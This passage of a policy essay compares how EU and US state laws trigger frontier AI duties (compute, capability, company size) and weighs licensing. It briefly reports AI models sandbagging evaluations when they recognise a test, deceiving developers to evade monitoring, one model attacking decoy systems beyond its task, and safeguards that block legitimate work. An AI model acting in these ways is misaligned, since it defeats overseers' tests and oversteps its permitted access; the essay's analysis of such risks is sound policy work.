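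A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

It is less clear how far the Act covers unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems that companies use internally, and adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to such use in practice. It would be hard to say how the Act applies to a company that keeps its best model to itself to speed up its own research.

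### The revoked federal order

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. For models above that threshold, the order required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs, the security measures protecting them and the results of safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

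The order also set a threshold for hardware. Anyone who owned a cluster of connected machines in one data center that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic, which draw roughly 145 megawatts. OpenAI's Abilene site has about ten times the threshold's computing power.

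President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The three states later adopted its threshold for models but not the one for clusters, and none of them requires a developer to announce a large training run in advance. So even with all three state laws in effect, American governments would learn less about who is preparing to train a frontier model than they would have under the order.

### California, New York and Illinois

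California's SB 53 was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

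A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
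- evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what the developer does about them. The compute threshold thus determines which companies must set capability thresholds, but each company chooses its own capability thresholds.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a release date, a list of languages and a description of intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The state can therefore learn about dangerous models before the public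 can use them.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and did $10 million of damage, its developer might not have to report it.

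The fines also have a gap because they apply only to large developers. A startup with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model above the threshold and skip the transparency report without risking a fine. The law's whistleblower protections, however, cover employees at every frontier developer who work on safety risks and report dangers or violations. These employees can sue if the company retaliates.

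New York's final law is very similar to California's. Governor Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without a new law. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

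Under New York's law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licensing rule, but the law gives the office no grounds for rejecting a company because its model is dangerous. A developer that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

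Illinois has the same filing rule and 72-hour deadline, and it protects whistleblowers as California does. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). Starting January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

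The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of documents that the developer redacted before publication. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

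Dougherty also reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. If that is about right, few developers would give up those customers to avoid reporting rules. New York's law applies to any model developed, released or operated even partly in the state, so a developer cannot avoid it just by training elsewhere. Congress could still override all three laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

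### When a developer modifies an existing model

Both the European and American rules count a developer's further training of its own model toward their compute thresholds. If a company trained a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and later used 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would cross the American threshold during that second stage.

In Europe, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, much more than most companies would use to adapt a model. A company that cannot find out the original figure can use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying such a model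 takes on all of the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For less powerful models, it only has to document its own changes.

The American laws may leave some modified models with no responsible developer. If a second company trained Llama 3.1 405B further with 7×10^25 operations, the combined total would be about 1.1×10^26, and the result would be a frontier model. But SB 53 also requires that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither Meta nor the second company would qualify, because each would have used less than 10^26. A court could decide that the second company inherits Meta's total, since the law requires including the original training run. But that reading would also make a small firm a frontier developer if it made minor changes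 to a model already above the threshold, which legislators probably did not intend.

### How many models do the laws cover?

Nobody has a complete count of the models above these thresholds, because many developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number is certainly higher now. Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP; the clearest example is Grok 4. Official lists should eventually help. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that file statements, but not of their models.

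When Belfield described the threshold of 10^26 in 2024, no known training run had exceeded it. He expected governments to raise it over time so that it would keep covering only a few systems, but they have not yet done so. The revenue test limits how many companies face the heavier American duties, but not how many of their models count. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. In Europe, the Commission can itself change the EU's threshold, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object.

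As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have announced a fine under these rules. This is weak evidence about compliance. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and the laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

### What the laws leave unrestricted

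None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, and none limits the number or size of training runs. A company could train ten models at 10^28 FLOP each, a hundred times the American threshold, as long as it produced the required documents and followed its own framework. It could even keep training a model it judged extremely dangerous, if its framework allowed this.

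The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to a prohibition, but it covers only the European market. The Commission could also use it only after a company had paid to train the model.

Ansari objects that existing thresholds ignore the compute a model uses after training. He compares a model that needs 10^26 FLOP of training to answer in a single attempt with one that might match it after only 10^24, by reasoning for longer or trying many times. The second model would be below every threshold in force. He surveys the EU Act, the revoked federal order and British plans, but not the state laws, which address some of the dangers of using a model. Under those laws, a large developer's framework must cover internal use, and incident reports can concern anything a frontier model does after training. But only training compute triggers these duties, so a developer with Ansari's second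 model would have none of them.

### Does disclosure change what developers do?

Disclosure rules might affect developers' behavior even though the rules forbid nothing. California's legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 makes the commitments in those frameworks enforceable. If a large developer promises to add certain safeguards before releasing a model that could help make biological weapons, then releases it without them, the attorney general can seek a fine. The state can also penalize a developer's false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

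The reports could also give governments time to respond. Belfield notes that until recently governments learned about new models only when companies announced them publicly or chose to give notice. A regulator that reads about a dangerous capability in a quarterly summary can warn other agencies or ask for new powers before the model is released. Belfield expected compliance to cost developers a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model.

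A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, and SB 53 does not say how strict a framework must be. A developer may also weaken its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could release a model under the looser rules before explaining the change. The embarrassment of explaining it publicly might deter the company. Illinois's auditors will make it harder to ignore a framework, but they cannot require the company to write a better one.

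The American fines are probably too small to deter a large developer by themselves. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, compared with up to $600 million in Europe. The states therefore depend more on reputational damage and on employees willing to report what they see. Reputational damage is a weaker deterrent when the most sensitive information is confidential. All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws, understandably, because these documents could help attackers.

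It is too early to tell whether disclosure works. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York and Illinois will not publish their first summaries of incidents until 2028 and 2029. The leading developers' frameworks are poor evidence of the law's effect, because those companies had frameworks before the law required them. It would be stronger evidence if companies that used to publish little began to describe their tests in detail, or if a developer delayed a profitable release because its own framework required it to.

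## Should rules be triggered by compute, capability or company size?

Every law in the previous section uses a model's training compute as its first test. California, New York and Illinois add a revenue test, which places most of the duties on large developers, and let each of those developers decide how to judge whether a model's capabilities are dangerous. A legislature could instead start with what a model can do or which company built it.

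An ideal trigger would let regulators identify which models to watch before developers train them, and would leave little room for legal dispute. It would cover dangerous models, exempt harmless ones and stay accurate for years. Compute, capability and company size each fall short on at least one of these criteria.

| Test | Training compute | Measured capability | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
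| Known before training? | Yes, as an estimate | No | Yes |
| Hard to dispute? | Mostly, if the law says what to count | No | Yes, for revenue |
| Catches dangerous models? | Many at the frontier, few efficient copies | Those that testers examine well | Only those from large developers |
| Spares harmless models? | Most small ones | Yes, after testing | Only those from small developers |
| How fast does it age? | Within a few years | Slowly, but the tests age quickly | Slowly |

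### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute to trigger rules, but concede that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training compute lowers a model's average error in predicting text, lower error usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk. But ability can jump while the error falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm an ability causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend against that misuse.

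Supporters of compute thresholds prefer them because a regulator can apply them early and cheaply. Developers already estimate how much compute a large training run will need so they can budget for it, and a cloud company could confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, since a developer can train its model to do badly on just the benchmark being used.

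A compute threshold also spares most small organizations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, ten times as much as 10^25. They also cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost a little over $30 million by the end of 2026, so the threshold would exempt fewer startups each year.

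Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would use it to trigger mainly light duties: notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The results would then determine whether the developer needs expensive safeguards. They would also let compute trigger a few urgent precautions, such as protecting a large training run from theft, as long as the developer can drop them after showing that the model is harmless. Other regulators use thresholds similarly. American environmental officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment, and the EU requires extra assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

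*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to keep the option of changing what a threshold measures as well as its value.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Choosing either number means predicting that new dangers appear at about that scale, and she finds that researchers are bad at such predictions. Scaling laws reliably forecast a model's error on text, but not what the model will be able to do. Coding performance has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of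 compute, while other abilities have been much more erratic. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models.

Hooker adds that the relationship is changing as small models improve. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

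This comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the difference in model size suggests, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the usual formula gives roughly 7×10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4×10^24 for Falcon. Falcon was 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still outperformed it, which supports Hooker's point that compute is a loose proxy. But both models were far below any general threshold in law, so the comparison doesn't show that a threshold missed a dangerous model.

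Her biology example is more troubling. A model called xTrimoPGLM used six times as much compute as the biology threshold in Biden's executive order, but did not appear much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological data to just under half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that a biology threshold makes sense. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality.

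Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. Governments have mostly used them to decide which developers must report and run tests, so a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold loses only some time and money. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute gives the same rating to two models when only one has had safety training, because testing can tell them apart. It also means that her objection is stronger against a rule that prohibited models based on compute alone.

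A compute threshold used as a first filter misses dangerous models that fall below it. Nobody has to test those models, so more accurate tests at the next stage make no difference. Whether compute is an adequate first filter therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models developers can build with little compute.

### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability every year. If efficiency triples annually, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take less than 4×10^24 three years later. That is below even the European threshold, so a developer could fall outside the rules without trying to evade them.

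Developers can also greatly reduce the compute needed to train a small model by distilling a large one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The EU's recital on synthetic data would count the operations that generated the data, but does not mention the earlier training of the model that produced it. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build on existing models, including fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing parts of one and enlarging one. Hooker points out that a product may combine several models, none above the threshold, and that an agent with software tools can do far more than the same model alone.

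The most important route is to use more compute for inference, by letting the model reason for longer or try many times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) presents a mathematical model that reproduces a pattern other researchers had observed, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. If gaining ten percentage points takes ten times the starting compute, gaining twenty takes a hundred times.

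Repeated attempts matter for safety because they raise a model's chance of success without changing its training compute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Repeated attempts help only when someone can recognize a correct answer, which is often easy in hacking because an attack either gets into the target or fails.

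In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improving a model after its main training run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but they doubted that this would let a model skip several generations. Some of the techniques also work better on larger models, so the models with the most training compute may stay ahead. To allow for future improvements, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would.

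They also recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much and recounting compute for every modified version would be a burden. That advice is now outdated, because around September 2024 researchers found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months. The American and European laws improve on the advice by counting both stages.

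### What GPT-5 did to the argument

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the idea that the most capable models use the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds because the leading language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern.

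Epoch AI explains the reversal with a simplified comparison. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were catching up or already ahead in coding.

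One exception doesn't make compute useless as a first filter, because the filter only has to separate models that need testing from those that don't, not rank them. Epoch AI also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training would soon need so much compute that developers would have to increase the total again. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5.

The level of the threshold is a more serious problem. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and Illinois have chosen would have missed most of the best models until at least September 2025. It would also have covered some very large models that were no better than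 their rivals. The European threshold, which is ten times lower, would probably have covered many more of the leading models.

Ansari goes further and calls it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. He is right that compute alone does not determine capability, but it still matters, and he would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen. He would also add controls on inference, and 15 of the 20 he examines rely on technology that major providers already sell or use. He rates none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in controls. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, but inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, and inspecting them would intrude on users' privacy.

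A threshold for inference compute would also be hard to set, since a developer cannot know during training how much compute its customers will later buy. A regulator could address part of the problem by requiring testers to give the model as many attempts and as much reasoning time as a well-funded attacker could afford.

### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a compute threshold, because developers can build models with dangerous abilities using less compute. But it is also a reason to raise the threshold, because more developers can afford to build such models and a regulator may be unable to supervise them all. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma. They add that society's defenses could improve, making a model of a given ability less dangerous over time, and that regulators may learn that models they once worried about are harmless.

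Regulators could have many models to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. These projections date from April 2025, before GPT-5 departed from the trend, so they may be too high. In an earlier paper, Ansari cites a proposal from Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would leave fewer models to supervise, but it would give the European rule the same gap as the American ones.

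Some researchers would let the threshold move automatically. Hooker proposes that regulators focus on the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures and compared with models of the same type. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay and also suggests thresholds that change over time. Cohere, whose research lab Hooker led, develops AI and so has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover. Heim and Koessler describe a simpler version that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. If that run were Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25 FLOP.

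If the threshold updates automatically, regulators don't have to keep defending new numbers, and a percentile makes their workload predictable. But a percentile only ranks models against each other, and a model does not become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one. If 30% of new models could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for the top 10% would not cover most of them. Under the simpler version, one company's very large training run would raise the threshold for everyone else. Regulators would also need performance data on every model in the ranking before they could use Hooker's index to choose which ones to test.

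Another proposal is to count effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because researchers disagree about which performance measure to use for the adjustment and a developer might have to reveal trade secrets to prove its figure. They think effective compute is more useful inside companies, which can use it to decide when to repeat safety tests on a model in training.

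### A capability threshold in practice

A capability threshold consists of a description of an ability, a test for it and a consequence. OpenAI set its own in its Preparedness Framework, and GPT-6 Astra is the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in "many well-protected systems", without a human directing each step.

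Under that description, testers have to equip the model as a competent attacker would, and a model that only helps an expert find flaws does not qualify. Two honest testers could disagree about how many systems are "many" and which ones count as "well-protected", but they would probably agree about whether a model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

OpenAI acted before it was certain that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule them out, based on internal tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity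 Level*. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the critical designation on September 1.

OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Under OpenAI's framework, then, a model that reaches the Critical level can still be released, but it requires stronger safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and monitoring of the model's use of tools. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to more users through its program for defenders.

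These safeguards can also inconvenience ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned they could flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. They also fail to block some prohibited requests. In tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In real use, OpenAI's monitoring might catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

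OpenAI used a capability threshold to determine that Astra, unlike its earlier models, needed special protection against misuse in hacking. A compute threshold could not have shown this. But OpenAI could apply the capability threshold only once it had a model to test, so for some time before the first warning, it may have had a critically capable model under weaker security than its own framework required. A compute threshold could have required the stronger security before training began.

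Capability is also different from behavior. OpenAI gave its models difficult tasks and tested whether they would try to enter prohibited systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable model, went after decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests without the safeguards used in the released product, while Astra kept to its assigned task, according to The National CIO Review. A threshold based only on what a model can do when asked would miss the danger from a weaker model that does harmful things without being asked.

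### Why capability is hard to measure

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts to break into a system has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.99^50 = 0.605), yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once for an attacker who ran it 500 times. Testers can reduce the uncertainty with more attempts, but a realistic attack may take a model hours and require an expert to judge the result.

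Results also depend on how testers phrase the task, since small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. The timing of the evaluation matters too, because later training can add abilities. Heim and Koessler advise testing a model with all the enhancements a user could give it, and repeating the tests periodically and for each new family of models. They think testing every minor modification would be impractical.

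A test also becomes less useful as models improve. Once the leading models solve nearly every task in a set, the scores no longer distinguish a model that barely solves the hardest task from one that solves it easily, and testers need harder tasks. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations soon after Astra's release. On September 22, it noted the change in the model's system card, the document that reports its test results, and published Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). A law that named a particular test would soon require an outdated one. Describing the ability in words instead could make the law last longer, but would leave more room for argument.

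Companies have reasons to choose tests that suit them. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could select the easier evaluations or deliberately get a low score (sandbagging). A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge if it could tell that it was being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. This possibility makes the results of OpenAI's decoy tests harder to interpret, because a model that respected its limits and a model that recognized the trap would behave identically.

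OpenAI reached its conclusions about Astra largely through its own evaluations. It announced a result that restricted its own product, so there is little reason to suspect that it understated the danger. A developer's report that its model is just below a threshold will be harder to trust. Checking such a claim takes far more access and expertise than checking a compute figure. In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had the expertise, and they found no mature group of outside testers to rely on.

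### Regulating the company

A third approach is to regulate the companies at the frontier rather than classify their models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is the wrong unit for regulation because the frontier moves so quickly that "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". Rules for companies could cover all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and security. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also recommends focusing on the companies that develop frontier systems. It proposes starting with broad duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, having regulators closely oversee how each company meets them, and adding more specific rules as good practice becomes clear.

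Company-based rules avoid several problems with counting compute. They don't depend on whether a developer's best model took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, how much of that was post-training, or whether the product combines several models. They also suit the way developers work, since most research compute goes to experiments rather than the final training of a released model. A regulator that supervises the whole company can ask about a dangerous experiment that never became a product.

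Revenue is a convenient measure of size because companies already calculate it for their accounts, and a regulator can know it before a training run begins. The state laws also count affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a large company to avoid the $500 million threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a law based on revenue alone would also cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarket chains. It still needs a test for serious AI development, and all three states use compute. A large company whose models were all trained with just under 10^26 FLOP is therefore exempt, whatever its revenue.

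A revenue test also exempts well-funded startups that have sold little so far, and developers that give their models away or keep them for their own research. Foreign developers may fall below the limit for the same reasons, and a US state would struggle to examine the accounts of a foreign developer that publishes little and has no office in the state. These developers are not always the least risky. Some have fewer safety staff than the large companies, and no government can recall a model after its weights are released.

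Spending on computing would be a better measure of size than revenue. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million covers only the rented chips for the final training run. At the three developers Denain and Wu studied, final training took about 10% to 23% of the research compute budget. At those shares, a company that spent $70 million on final runs would spend roughly $300 million to $700 million on research compute in total. A threshold of perhaps $200 million a year would therefore cover many well-funded startups that a revenue test misses, but not a small company that distilled or fine-tuned someone else's model for a few million dollars.

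Rules for whole companies can also be too broad. A large developer may release dozens of small models for tasks such as translation, and fully assessing each one would waste time. A regulator could avoid this by scaling duties to each model's risk, but it would then have to measure that risk, either roughly through compute or more directly through tests.

### Combining the triggers

Heim and Koessler's design uses compute to decide which models developers must test, and test results to decide which safeguards those models need. A harmless model above the compute threshold is tested and then spared the expensive safeguards, but a dangerous model below it goes untested. Suppose eight of ten dangerous models are above the threshold, and testing identifies 90% of those eight. The two stages together would find about seven of the ten, and even perfect tests would find only eight.

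To catch the others, a law needs more than one trigger for testing. Heim and Koessler suggest that compute could be used alongside the number of users, to cover the most widely used models, or alongside capability evaluations. A law could also require tests from any developer above a certain size. The table shows how such rules would treat four imaginary models. The compute rule uses the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the company rule covers only large developers, and the combined rule requires tests if either applies.

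| Model | Compute rule | Company rule | Combined rule with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, 5×10^26 FLOP, harmless | Covers it | Covers it | Tests it, then lifts the heavier duties |
| Large developer, 5×10^25 FLOP, dangerous | Misses it | Covers it | Tests it and requires safeguards |
| Startup, 2×10^26 FLOP, dangerous | Covers it | Misses it | Tests it and requires safeguards |
| Startup, 10^24 FLOP, dangerous | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

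In the second and third rows, each trigger catches dangerous models that the other misses. The state laws impose most duties only on developers that have both trained a model above the compute threshold and earned more than $500 million, so those duties don't cover the dangerous models in either row. A few duties do apply to smaller frontier developers. Covering developers that meet either condition would bring in more companies, but legislators could limit the burden by requiring only notice and basic tests from the added companies.

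The order of the duties also matters. A developer could give notice and protect its systems from theft before a run that is likely to exceed the compute threshold. It would test the model during training, before its employees began to use it widely, and again before release. Only the test results would trigger the most expensive safeguards, such as limiting certain functions to approved customers. Astra's history suggests that the tests during training deserve particular attention, because thieves can try to steal a dangerous model before its developer prepares to release it.

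To cover the startup in the last row, a regulator would need the power to designate an individual model after scientists issue a warning or misuse is discovered. The European Commission has this power, but the three states do not. Designation would often come late, especially for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Such models would also not stay rare for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says any frontier capability will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". A capability threshold that binds only the leading developers would then mostly provide time to prepare. For an ability like Astra's, software companies could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

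## What would licensing add, and who would decide?

Whichever trigger a law uses, someone has to decide what happens when a test shows a model is dangerous. OpenAI made that decision itself after it placed Astra at its Critical level, and the state laws also leave it to the developer. Licensing would give the decision to a public authority, whose approval the developer would need before going ahead.

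A license can apply to training, internal use or release. A developer would need a training license before starting a large run, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It would need an internal-use license before employees or automated agents used the trained model inside the company, and a release license before anyone outside the company got access. An authority that decides later has better evidence, but by then a thief may have copied the model, or the model may already have done damage.

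### Drugs, germs and reactors

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed licenses for the wide release of frontier models and possibly for their development. A regulator that relies on fines acts only after a developer has broken a rule, which is too late if the first violation kills people. Governments therefore require permission in advance in industries such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Anderljung and colleagues would require it for AI only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. OpenAI's findings about Astra are much closer to the kind of evidence they had in mind.

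Drug approval is the usual template for a release license. A manufacturer must show that a drug has passed the required tests before selling it, and a regulator who isn't convinced can refuse approval. But a drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, so researchers can test it on people like those who will take it. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, its developer keeps changing it, and customers can connect it to tools that the testers never tried. Drug trials also take years, and a model would be obsolete by the end of a trial that long. In the United States, a drug company also needs clearance well before the sale stage, when it first wants to test a new drug on people.

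Anderljung and colleagues think AI may need an earlier check too. Models could be stolen, developers let employees and contractors use them long before the public can, and some developers may never release a model, instead using it to invent things they can sell. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each training run before it begins.

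One precedent for licensing is the U.S. Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and allow inspections, whether or not they sell anything. A similar rule for AI would govern who can access a dangerous model's weights and how well the company must guard them.

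Nuclear reactors are another common comparison. A utility needs permission to build a reactor and to run it, because an accident can happen before the plant sells any electricity. The same reasoning supports licensing the training and internal use of AI. However, engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, and nobody can tell from a training plan whether the model will deceive its testers. An authority that licensed training could check the developer's security, its planned tests and its ability to shut down a run. It could not certify that the model would be safe, so it would have to decide again once the model existed.

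### What three bills would let an authority refuse

Sanders' data center bill would ban construction until certain conditions are met, including federal approval of AI products before release, but it leaves the approval system to later laws. Three other bills would give federal officials direct power over models or their developers.

| Bill | What officials could refuse or stop | Who decides | Penalties |
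|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release by a developer that has not cooperated with testing | Secretary of Energy | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use or release, in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and prison for willful violations |
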